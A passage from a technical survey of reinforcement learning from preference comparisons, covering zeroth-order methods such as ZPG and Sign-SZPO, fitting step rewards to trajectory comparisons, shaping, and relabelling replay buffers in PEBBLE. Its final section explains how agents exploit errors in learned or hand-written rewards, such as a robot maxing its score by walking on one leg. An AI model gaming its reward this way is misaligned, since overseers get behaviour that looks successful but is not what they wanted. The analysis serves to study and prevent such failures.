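The bracket estimates how much the perturbation increases expected latent utility, $J(\theta + \mu z) - J(\theta)$, and dividing by $\mu$ turns this increase into a slope. Multiplying the slope along a random direction by that direction gives, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient, so the estimate is scaled by $d$. REINFORCE also estimates the policy gradient from samples, but it relies on the randomness of the policy's actions and has to differentiate their log-probabilities, whereas ZPG perturbs the parameters and needs no derivatives.

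For the logistic function, the inverse link is the log-odds, $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 73 of 100 judges prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory, the estimated difference is $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$. A true difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, and with 100 judges the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. A single judge is not enough, because the share would be 0 or 1 and its log-odds infinite.

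The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. In the earlier gamble, let P be the current policy and Q the perturbed one, and suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Inverting each pair's vote share before averaging recovers Q's true lead of 2 in expected utility. If the algorithm pooled the votes first, Q's 48.8% share would give log-odds of −0.05, and the step would go the wrong way.

This works only if the judges disagree often enough for the size of a difference to be estimated. Q's good outcome is worth 9 more than P's, so only about one vote in 8,100 would go against it. With 1,000 judges and a limit of 0.001 on the shares, the settings in Zhang and Ying's main experiment, no log-odds can exceed 6.9. Q's estimated lead then falls from 2 to 1.4, which still has the right sign. The same limit gives the wrong sign for the rare-disaster policy from the previous section, which has a 5%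 chance of −100. That policy is worse than P by 4.1, but the algorithm would estimate its lead as $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 6.9 = +0.6$ and step toward it.

### The convergence rate

Zhang and Ying assume that expected utility changes smoothly with the parameters and that each trajectory's latent utility lies between 0 and the episode length $H$. They then show that, with suitable settings, the squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update satisfies

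$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 = O\!\left( \frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2 \sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{H d\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{N}} \right).$$

The first term is the usual one for climbing by random perturbations, and it shrinks as the number of updates $T$ grows. The second comes from having finitely many judges. The log-odds of a noisy share differ on average from the log-odds of the true share, and dividing by $\mu$ magnifies the error, so $\mu$ cannot be as tiny as it can when an algorithm sees exact values. The third comes from randomness in the trajectories and shrinks with more pairs.

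A small gradient means that the policy has reached a flat place, which need not be the best policy or even a good one. To bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, the bound on the total number of judgements is

$$TMN = O\!\left( \frac{d^8 H^3}{\epsilon^5} \log\frac{d}{\epsilon} \right).$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by more than 256. The notation also omits a constant that depends on how steep the inverse link is near certainty. For a logistic link and episodes of 20 steps, that steepness is about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. So the theorem shows that the number of judgements grows polynomially in the number of parameters, but it isn't useful for deciding how many judges to hire.

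### Tests against PPO and DPO

The test environment was a grid of 25 squares with random rewards and penalties, and each episode lasted 20 steps. With probability 0.4, a disturbance reversed the agent's move. The experiment compared ZPG, and a variant that perturbs one block of parameters at a time, against three other methods. These were PPO on a learned reward; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons; and online DPO, which updates its reference policy during training. Simulated judges followed either the Bradley-Terry model or a Weibull model, in which the order of presentation affects the answer. The table gives the final policies' average returns, each with an uncertainty of about 0.09.

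| Method | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG, block version | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| PPO on a learned reward | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

ZPG's lead over PPO is modest, and in the first column the error ranges overlap. PPO was also at a disadvantage because its reward model was trained only on trajectories from the untrained starting policy, while ZPG collected new comparisons as it improved. In the Weibull tests, ZPG had the correct link function and the other methods assumed Bradley-Terry. DPO's collapse is less surprising given that its derivation requires a deterministic environment and its penalty for moving away from the reference policy kept it close to a poor one.

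The results in the first two columns required 1,000 updates, with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 judges per pair. That is a billion judgements to train a policy with 100 parameters. Using 100 judges per pair cut the number of judgements by nine tenths with no clear loss in the final return, although training became less steady. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit the method's use, and they suggest using AI judges or reusing answers from earlier updates.

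### Fewer judges

Zhang and Ying (2025) soon removed the need for a panel with *Sign-SZPO*, which uses only the majority's verdict. Each update moves the policy by a fixed multiple of the perturbation, forwards if the perturbed policy wins and backwards if it loses. With one comparison per update, this is almost the search-engine algorithm of 2009, except that a loss also moves the policy. The link function can be unknown, provided it is symmetric and smooth and increases with the difference in utility.

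Majority voting loses the protection against gambles. Votes on single trajectories favour P over Q, and adding voters only makes that result more certain. *Sign-SZPO* addresses this by showing the judge batches of trajectories and asking which batch is better on average. The votes can still fail to separate two policies that are close in value, but the smallest difference they can detect shrinks roughly as $H/\sqrt{D}$ for batches of size $D$. In the gamble, batches of two are enough. Q's pair averages 0, 5 or 10, and Q wins 63% of the votes. Rejecting the rare disaster takes batches of eight. These batch sizes are enough only if the judge can average several episodes mentally, and Zhang and Ying doubt that people can do this for large batches.

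They tested the method on two simulated robots with one pair of trajectories per update. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 parameters, far too many for the $d^8$ bound to be practical. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, with a Bradley-Terry judge, ZPG scored 1,734 and Sign-SZPO 1,589, while online DPO scored 537, an evolution strategy 169 and PPO on a learned reward 9. When the judge's probabilities instead rose linearly with the difference in return, ZPG, which still assumed a logistic link, fell to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO scored 1,542. ZPG and Sign-SZPO also had the two highest scores on Hopper, a one-legged robot, under both judges.

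These results are the best evidence that comparison-only search can work with few answers, but the test conditions were favorable. Every method started from a policy that already imitated an expert, and the robots' movements involve little randomness, so one trajectory represents its policy well and gambles like Q rarely arise. The wrong link function may explain less of ZPG's drop than it seems, because if a pair gets only one vote, ZPG's inverted share can take only two values and its update has the same form as Sign-SZPO's.

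### More parameters

Perturbing one block of parameters at a time reduces the work in each update without changing the convergence rate. It also lets several agents work on different blocks in parallel. In the grid, dividing the panel of 1,000 among more blocks sped up learning but led to a worse final policy, because each pair then had fewer judges. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) combines blocks with majority votes. Each device perturbs its own block, asks its local judges, and sends back one bit. For a fixed total number of trajectories, the paper's convergence bound does not depend on the number of devices. Dividing the work therefore reduces the number of updates but not the number of trajectories that people must judge.

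A language model has billions of parameters, and there the usual reply is that few of them matter at any one time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, assume that the gradient is approximately sparse, with most of its length in a small number $s$ of its entries. Their method, ComPO, tries $m$ random perturbations $z_i$, records each result as $y_i = \pm 1$, and looks for the sparse direction $g$ that agrees best with all of them:

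$$\hat g = \arg\max_g \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\, z_i^\top g \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert g \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{s},\ \lVert g \rVert_2 \le 1.$$

In practice, they perturb only the model's output layer and discard small entries of the estimated direction.

ComPO needs no new responses or human judgments because it uses stored pairs of responses that people have already ranked. A perturbation of the policy counts as an improvement if it makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Chen and colleagues apply this to pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the model, where DPO-style training can lower the probability of the preferred response as well. They report higher length-adjusted win rates on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their convergence guarantee also assumes that these likelihood tests agree with the true objective. ZPG does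 not need this assumption because its judges see what the perturbed policy actually does.

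## Fitting a reward for each step to comparisons of whole trajectories

Most methods that search by comparison alone use each of the judge's answers for one update and then discard it. An agent can learn more from the answers by fitting a function to them, because the function can then score new trajectories without consulting the judge. A policy gradient can use one score per trajectory, but TD learning needs a reward for each step, and the judge has compared only whole trajectories.

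### A utility for the whole trajectory

The first systems of this kind scored only whole trajectories. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* introduced the approach in 2011, and *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) extended it to choose more informative questions. The application was swarm robotics, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward each robot should get. In each round, the robot demonstrates a trajectory, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot refits its estimate of the expert's utility and searches for a better policy.

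The estimated utility of a trajectory is linear, $\hat u(\tau) = w^\top \psi(\tau)$. The robot groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters, and $\psi(\tau)$ lists the fraction of time it spent in each. Akrour and colleagues did not estimate utility from the policy's parameters, because a small change in one weight of a neural network can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle. In simulations of an underpowered car and of cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

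Because $\psi$ contains fractions of the total time, the contribution of a visit to a cluster depends on the trajectory's length. Wirth and colleagues point out that such features cannot be written as features of individual states. This does not matter for policy search, but a TD learner needs a reward $r_t$ at each step, which these features do not provide.

### A sum of step rewards

The usual solution is to assume that the latent utility is a sum and to fit its terms:

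$$\hat u(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The judge still compares whole trajectories, but the learned reward $\hat r$ takes a single state and action as its input. It can be a table, a linear function or, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, a neural network. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's lead under the current estimate, $\hat u(\tau^+) - \hat u(\tau^-)$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the observed answer a probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$, and the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over all the answers. For one answer, the loss and its gradient are

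$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \nabla L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \hat r(s_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t \nabla \hat r(s_t^-, a_t^-)\Big].$$

Moving down this gradient raises the reward of every step in the winning trajectory and lowers the reward of every step in the losing one. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer.

In the two-step example, suppose the table starts with all zeros and the learning rate is 1. The judge first prefers Ac to Ad. The model gave this answer a probability of one half, so the entry for c after A rises to 0.5 and the entry for d after A falls to −0.5. The entry for A stays at zero because A occurs in both trajectories. Next, the judge prefers Ac to Bc. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.62, so both entries for Ac rise by 0.38 and both entries for Bc fall by 0.38. The algorithm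 divides the credit equally between A and c because this comparison contains no information about which of them mattered, and only other comparisons can separate them. With enough answers about every pair and a shrinking learning rate, the table settles at $+1$ for c after A, $-1$ for d after A and 0 everywhere else.

Akrour and colleagues used a different loss, the ranking support vector machine (SVM), which was also the most common choice among the methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed. It minimises

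$$\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - \Delta_i),$$

where $C$ sets the weight of the answers against the penalty on large parameters. Each answer pushes with full force until the winner leads by 1 and then stops pushing. This works well for a judge who never errs. The logistic loss, by contrast, can always fall further for such a judge if all the differences grow, so the estimates never settle without a penalty.

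If the judge does make errors, the SVM ignores how often they occur. Suppose the agent asks about all six pairs equally often and $C$ is large. Whether Ac is worth 1.5, 2 or 3, the SVM scores Ac one unit above Bc and Bd, and scores Bc and Bd one unit above Ad. A and B therefore look equally good under the uniform policy, although the true policy gradient points toward B when Ac is worth 1.5 and toward A when it is worth 3. The logistic loss recovers this difference, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

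### When the utility is not a sum

Summing the step rewards assumes that the judge is Markovian, meaning that a step's contribution depends on the state and action at that step and not on anything earlier. Wirth and colleagues warn that this assumption easily fails if the judge knows more about the state than the policy does.

Suppose the agent's sensors give the same reading after A as after B. The table then has only four entries, for A, B, c and d, so the estimates for Ac and Bd must add up to the same number as those for Ad and Bc, but the true sums are 3 and 1. If the agent asks about all pairs equally often, the best logistic fit gives c a reward 0.90 higher than d and gives A and B equal rewards. The agent is therefore indifferent between Ac and Bc, although the judge prefers Ac 73% of the time, and more answers do not correct this.

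The assumption can also fail when the agent sees everything. In the simulated cancer trials described earlier, the ranking of survivors depended partly on their highest toxicity in any month. Monthly rewards can't add up to this maximum unless the state includes the highest toxicity so far.

Adding history to the state makes the sum of step rewards valid again, but it gives the learner more states to learn about. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a compact version in which the agent summarises its history as a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. The agent fits the reward to beliefs instead of observations. To compute beliefs, it also has to learn a model of the environment. Part of the paper's error bound vanishes as the number of comparisons grows, but the part caused by errors in the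 model remains.

### Different rewards, the same preferences

Even when the sum is correct, the comparisons do not determine its terms. Each row of this table gives a step reward for the two-step example.

| Step reward | A | c after A | d after A | B | c or d after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paid at the first choice | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of the logistic fit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

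The first two rows give the same four totals, and the totals in the third are all lower by 1. All three therefore predict exactly the same preferences. They differ by the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier, which adds the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state to every step:

$$r'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a trajectory, the additions sum to $\Phi$ at the last state minus $\Phi$ at the first. If $\Phi$ is zero at every final state and all trajectories start in the same state, each total shifts by the same amount. Setting $\Phi$ to 2 after A and 1 after B turns the first row into the second.

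The third row uses the value function of the uniform policy as $\Phi$, so its entries are that policy's advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using any policy's advantages as the step reward doesn't change which policy is best. This is because the expected sum of these advantages along another policy's trajectory equals the difference between the two policies' expected returns.

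Both rows have the same best policy, but the second is easier for a TD learner because its reward for the first choice already favours A. Shaping can also change the best policy if the agent discounts rewards and the fitted sum does not. Suppose the learned reward subtracts 10 for choosing A and adds 10 on the next step. The undiscounted totals stay the same, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other rewards given at the end, Ac is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 12 = 0.8$ and Bc is worth 0.9, so the agent chooses B.

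Adding a constant to the reward at every step causes a different problem. If all trajectories have the same length, the constant shifts every total equally, so the comparisons contain no information about it. Its value then depends on the starting parameters and on any penalty used during fitting. Suppose the agent can also end the episode after one step, for a reward of 0. With the rewards in the first row, it prefers Ac, which is worth 2. If the fitted reward is lower by 3 at every step, Ac is worth −4 and stopping is worth −3, so the agent stops. If the constant is too high, an agent that should finish quickly will delay.

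Comparing complete episodes of different lengths can determine the constant, but comparing clips of equal length can't, even if the clips come from episodes that vary in length. A designer who uses such clips can avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long.

### A reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask how much harder learning becomes when preferences replace rewards. Their answer is an interface that sits between the judge and an existing algorithm and supplies the numbers the algorithm expects. It works as follows:

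1. Run a random policy once to get a reference trajectory $\tau_0$, and start with a set of candidate reward functions.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, check whether all remaining candidates roughly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$. If they do, return that difference without asking the judge.
3. If they disagree, ask the judge to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, convert the share of wins into a difference in latent utility, and return it.
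4. Remove the candidates that fit the differences measured so far poorly.

If $\tau_0$ is Bc in the example, Ac gets a reward of 1 because the judge prefers Ac to Bc 73% of the time. Ad gets −1 and Bd gets 0. These rewards are the latent utilities minus 1, and subtracting this constant is harmless because the labels are for complete trajectories.

The guarantee has several conditions. The true reward must be among the candidates. The link function $\sigma$ must be known, with $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ and a slope of at least $\alpha > 0$ over the range of possible differences. Finally, the algorithm must still find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when every reward is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. Under these conditions, it finds such a policy in the same number of episodes as it would need with true rewards. The number of questions is at most of order

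$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_R$ is the eluder dimension of the candidates, roughly the number of mistakes a learner can make before it has identified the right one. The number of questions therefore depends on how complicated the reward is and not on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the conditions on the link function matter. If the link function is unknown, the preferences may not determine the best policy, even when it could only be one of two functions. The same is true if the judge never errs, which makes the link function flat except for a jump at zero.

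As with ZPG, the bound can be very large because the logistic function is nearly flat for large differences. If totals can differ by 20, $1/\alpha^2$ is more than $10^{17}$, but for the example, where the largest difference is 2, it is only about 91. Feng and Fu (2025) prove in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* that the total shortfall of their algorithm grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but their bound has a similar problem. It also grows with the inverse of the smallest slope, which they take to be 2 for the logistic function. That function's slope never exceeds one quarter, and the inverse grows exponentially with the range of the totals.

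The reduction also does not solve the credit assignment problem. It converts preferences into numbers efficiently, but it does not divide a trajectory's total reward among its steps. If the judge compares trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory, and the learning algorithm must be able to work with those totals. To use standard algorithms that expect a reward at every step, Wang and colleagues have the judge compare individual state-action pairs by their immediate reward.

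### What is lost when feedback comes only at the end

Jia and colleagues address the missing step for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of trajectories. Each comes with its total reward $R$ but no step rewards. They choose the step reward $\hat r$ whose sums match the totals most closely in squared error, use it to fill in the missing rewards, and pass the result to any standard offline algorithm. If the true reward is one of the candidates in a class $\mathcal{R}$ and totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated return of any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

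$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $n$ is the number of trajectories. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ reaches a state-action pair and how often the policy that collected the data did.

Surprisingly, the ratio applies to single steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose the data comes from a policy that chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the actions don't affect the state. A policy that always takes the first action produces its trajectory about a million times as often as the random policy does, but it produces each state-action pair in that trajectory only twice as often. Earlier analyses generally needed the ratio for whole trajectories to be small.

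The proof relies on the Markov property, under which any beginning that leads to a state can be followed by any ending from that state. If the learned reward overrated some beginnings that lead to a frequently visited state and underrated others, no error in the endings could cancel both, and some trajectories would have the wrong total reward. A reward that fits the totals well therefore has nearly the same error on every beginning that leads to that state, and the opposite error on the endings. Such an error is a form of shaping, and it also cancels over the complete trajectories of a new policy.

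For Bradley-Terry preferences with totals between 0 and $V$, the same argument gives a similar bound with an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to their proof. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, so raising $V$ from 2 to 4 requires about 12,000 times as many comparisons.

They conclude that if feedback on each step works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms, not a lack of information in the totals. The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. The researchers trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and used each model to pick the best of 500 new solutions. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The theorem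 does not contradict this result or explain it away. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so covering the last state-action pair means covering the whole trajectory, which removes the advantage of counting single steps.

When the agent has to collect its own data, fitting the reward first can prevent it from ever finding the best action. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps, in which only the second choice matters. The true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. A false candidate gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both assign a total of 0.39 to action 2. If the fitting procedure happens to return the false candidate, the agent chooses action 2, and the total reward in every episode matches its estimate. It therefore never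 tries action 1 and loses 0.01 per episode. The loss is small and the example depends on unlucky tie-breaking, but more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Their remedy is to choose the reward and the Q-function together. The algorithm looks for a pair that fits the observed totals, nearly satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and promises a high return from the start, so that it explores trajectories that might be better. It finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in about

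$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the size of the function classes, and $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, measures how well a single distribution of data could cover every policy the agent might choose. The classes must contain the true reward and the optimal Q-function, and a Bellman update of any candidate must stay within a helper class. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs fewer episodes by a factor of only about $H$. For Bradley-Terry preferences the bound has the same form, with an additional constant that depends on how sharply the judge responds to differences.

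Chen and colleagues also prove that this near-equality does not always hold. For every dimension $d$, they construct a class of two-step problems with known transitions. With feedback at each step, an algorithm can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$ to get within 0.1 of the best with probability at least three quarters.

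In the construction, the agent has to find a hidden vector $v$ of length 1 among exponentially many candidates. Its first action names a candidate $a$, and the average rewards for the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + a^\top v + \max(0,\, a^\top v - \tfrac23)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a^\top v\big].$$

With feedback at each step, the agent can tell from $r_2$ how close its guess was, so it can work out $v$ from a modest number of guesses. In the total, the terms in $a^\top v$ cancel. The candidates are far enough apart that the maximum is zero for every wrong one, so each wrong candidate yields $\tfrac23$ and only $v$ yields $\tfrac79$, and the agent can do little better than try them one by one.

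The hint that disappears is a shaping term, which makes the best policy easy to find without changing which policy is best. Comparisons of whole trajectories do not restore it. A Bradley-Terry judge chooses evenly between any two wrong candidates and prefers $v$ to a wrong one only 53% of the time. The result is compatible with the upper bound because the coverability of these problems is as large as the number of candidates.

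## Training on a learned reward that keeps changing

A learned reward is reliable only for trajectories similar to those the judge has compared. As the agent improves, it soon produces different ones, so most systems keep collecting comparisons throughout training. They repeat a cycle in which the agent acts, the judge compares some of the results, the system refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, and the agent improves its policy on the new reward. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, but here the reward changes after every batch of comparisons.

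The effect of a changing reward depends on what the algorithm stores. An on-policy policy gradient method runs its current policy, scores the trajectories with the latest reward, makes an update and discards them. Old rewards then affect learning only through the policy and any value function trained alongside it. If the value function is only a baseline, an outdated one makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average unchanged. An off-policy TD learner keeps each step and its reward in a replay buffer and reuses them in many later updates. It therefore needs less experience, but after each refit of the reward function, the buffer still holds rewards from earlier versions, and the Q-function holds estimates built on them.

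### A stale reward in the buffer

In the two-step example, suppose the judge's first answer mistakenly favours Ad over Ac, which happens 12% of the time. The fitted reward is then $-0.5$ for c after A, $+0.5$ for d after A and 0 everywhere else. The agent tries c and d after A three times each and stores these rewards. After many more answers, the reward has settled at $+1$ for c and $-1$ for d, and the agent tries each action once more.

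| Action after A | Rewards in the buffer | Q-value without relabelling | Q-value with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | −0.5 three times, +1 once | −0.125 | +1 |
| d | +0.5 three times, −1 once | +0.125 | −1 |

The episode ends after the second choice, so the TD target for c or d is the stored reward, and each Q-value approaches the average reward across its four copies. This average is higher for d than for c. The error then carries over to the first choice. With $\gamma = 1$, the target for choosing A is the best Q-value after it, 0.125, while B is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses A and then d, the worst of the four trajectories, even though the current learned reward also ranks it last.

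Relabelling means recomputing every stored reward with the current reward function. All four copies of c then have a reward of $+1$ and all four copies of d have a reward of $-1$, so A is worth 1 and the agent chooses Ac. Relabelling needs no new answers or experience, because the stored states and actions are still accurate.

The Q-function still contains the old estimates, but they fade. With a learning rate of one half, one update from the relabelled buffer moves c from $-0.125$ to $0.44$ and d from $0.125$ to $-0.44$, which restores the right order. In a longer episode, the correction also has to propagate back through the earlier steps.

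### Solving for the Q-function again, 2016

An early system avoided both kinds of leftover. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an algorithm that could reuse all its experience without a model of the environment. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Fit a linear reward to all the preferences collected so far.
2. Recompute the reward of every stored step, and draw a fresh action from the current policy at every stored next state.
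3. Solve for the Q-function by least-squares TD.
4. Improve the policy, but limit how far it can move.
5. Run the new policy ten times and ask the judge to compare a promising new trajectory with the best one so far.

Least-squares TD doesn't adjust the Q-function a little at a time. It takes a linear Q-function with features $\varphi$ and finds the parameters at which the TD errors over the stored data balance out:

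$$\sum_i \varphi(s_i,a_i)\big[\hat r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big] = 0.$$

Because each iteration solves this equation afresh, the previous Q-function has no influence on the new one.

The limit in step 4 comes from relative entropy policy search. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected Q-value among those within a distance $\epsilon$ of the old one. As with the penalty for drift described earlier, the solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential factor, $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, up to a constant, where $\eta$ depends on $\epsilon$. For a single choice between two equally likely actions, $\epsilon = 0.11$ allows a shift to 73% and 27%, and $\epsilon = 0.5$ allows about 95% and 5%. A small limit prevents a provisional reward from doing much damage and keeps the trajectories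 varied, so the judge has something to compare.

The system needed few answers. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, it reached a median return of −211 after 15 iterations, with about one question per iteration. An earlier preference method reached −385 under the same conditions. However, the simulated judge never made a mistake, and the researchers made sure every run found an informative pair within the first three iterations.

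When the reward changes, the latest policy may also no longer be the best one so far, and relabelling doesn't solve this. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017), a dissertation that extends this work, therefore re-evaluates all earlier policies after each refit and starts the next improvement from the best of them. On average, the search went back 2.6 to 4.4 policies in a grid world, depending on $\epsilon$, and 0.5 to 1.1 policies in a pendulum swing-up task.

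### Discarding old data, 2017

A linear Q-function with a few hundred features is adequate for a pendulum but not for a video game seen as pixels. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and they chose algorithms that store little because the reward kept changing. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) on Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) on simulated robots. TRPO limits the change in the policy at each update, much as the 2016 system did. Acting, asking for preferences and refitting the reward ran in parallel, so the policy did not have to pause for an answer.

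Training on a shifting reward still required some changes. The researchers rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, because comparisons don't determine the zero point. They also adjusted TRPO's bonus for random behaviour, since an agent that has settled into a behaviour under one reward may explore too little when the reward changes.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents learned to play most of the games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. On Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress toward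 passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

Reward learning could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. Labels were no longer by far the largest expense. The researchers estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about \$25 in computing, while 5,000 labels would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage.

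### Relabelling the buffer, 2021

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, returned to off-policy learning in order to reuse experience. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random as well as for its return. For each stored step, it reduces the squared error

$$\big(Q(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2, \qquad \bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

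Here $\bar Q$ is a delayed copy of the Q-function and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to randomness in the policy. At regular intervals, PEBBLE collects a batch of preferences, refits the reward network and relabels the entire buffer. Because $\bar Q$ is delayed, estimates based on the old rewards persist for a while after the relabelling.

PEBBLE also adds a period of exploration before the first questions, because an untrained robot twitches at random and a person's comparison of two clips of twitching gives it little information. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent's only reward is for novelty, $\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ in the buffer. The person then has a variety of movements to compare, and PEBBLE later relabels the same experience to use as training data for the task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning from Human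 Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, had avoided poor early clips by first training the agent to imitate human players. Their agents learned games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but the method needs someone who can demonstrate the task.

With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. On six robot manipulation tasks, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, and it beat the PPO version. PEBBLE differs from the PPO version in several ways, and one of them, the novelty phase, also improved the PPO version on two of the three locomotion tasks when added to it. The best evidence for relabelling comes from a separate test on a four-legged robot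 with 1,400 answers, where relabelling alone improved performance considerably and adding the novelty phase improved it further.

Lee and colleagues also gave feedback themselves, and used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. The 2017 system used 900 to learn a sequence of backflips, although the two experiments were not designed to be compared.

### How agents exploit a learned reward

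An agent trained to maximise a learned reward tends to find trajectories whose reward is overestimated. Suppose a hundred trajectories are equally good, and the learned reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The trajectory with the highest learned reward will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. If the agent can search ten thousand trajectories, the figure rises to about 3.9. A stronger optimiser therefore finds larger errors, even if the learned reward is no less accurate on average.

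The learned reward's errors are usually largest for behavior the judge hasn't compared. Suppose an early policy in the two-step example always chooses c second. The judge sees only Ac and Bc, and the system learns correctly that Ac is better by 1. But the neural network also assigns a value to Bd, and it might put Bd 2 above Bc. The agent then switches to Bd, which the network scores 1 above Ac, though it is actually 1 worse. Now that the agent produces Bd, a judge who is still answering questions will prefer Ac to it 73% of the time, and training on those answers will correct the network, but if the questions have stopped, the error will remain.

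Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the reward is fitted only to comparisons from the beginning of training. Agents performed poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. On Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so it repeated the same movements in endless volleys. The learned reward accounted for losing points but not for scoring them, possibly because an untrained player loses many points and wins few.

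Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. In the PEBBLE experiments, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both. The person could see the one-legged walking in the clips and reject it, but judges can only reject what they notice in a one-second video.

Errors are harder to fix when the learned reward underrates an action. The agent may never try that action, as in the earlier example of a false candidate reward, and questions about its current behaviour then can't uncover the mistake.

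### Which pairs to ask about

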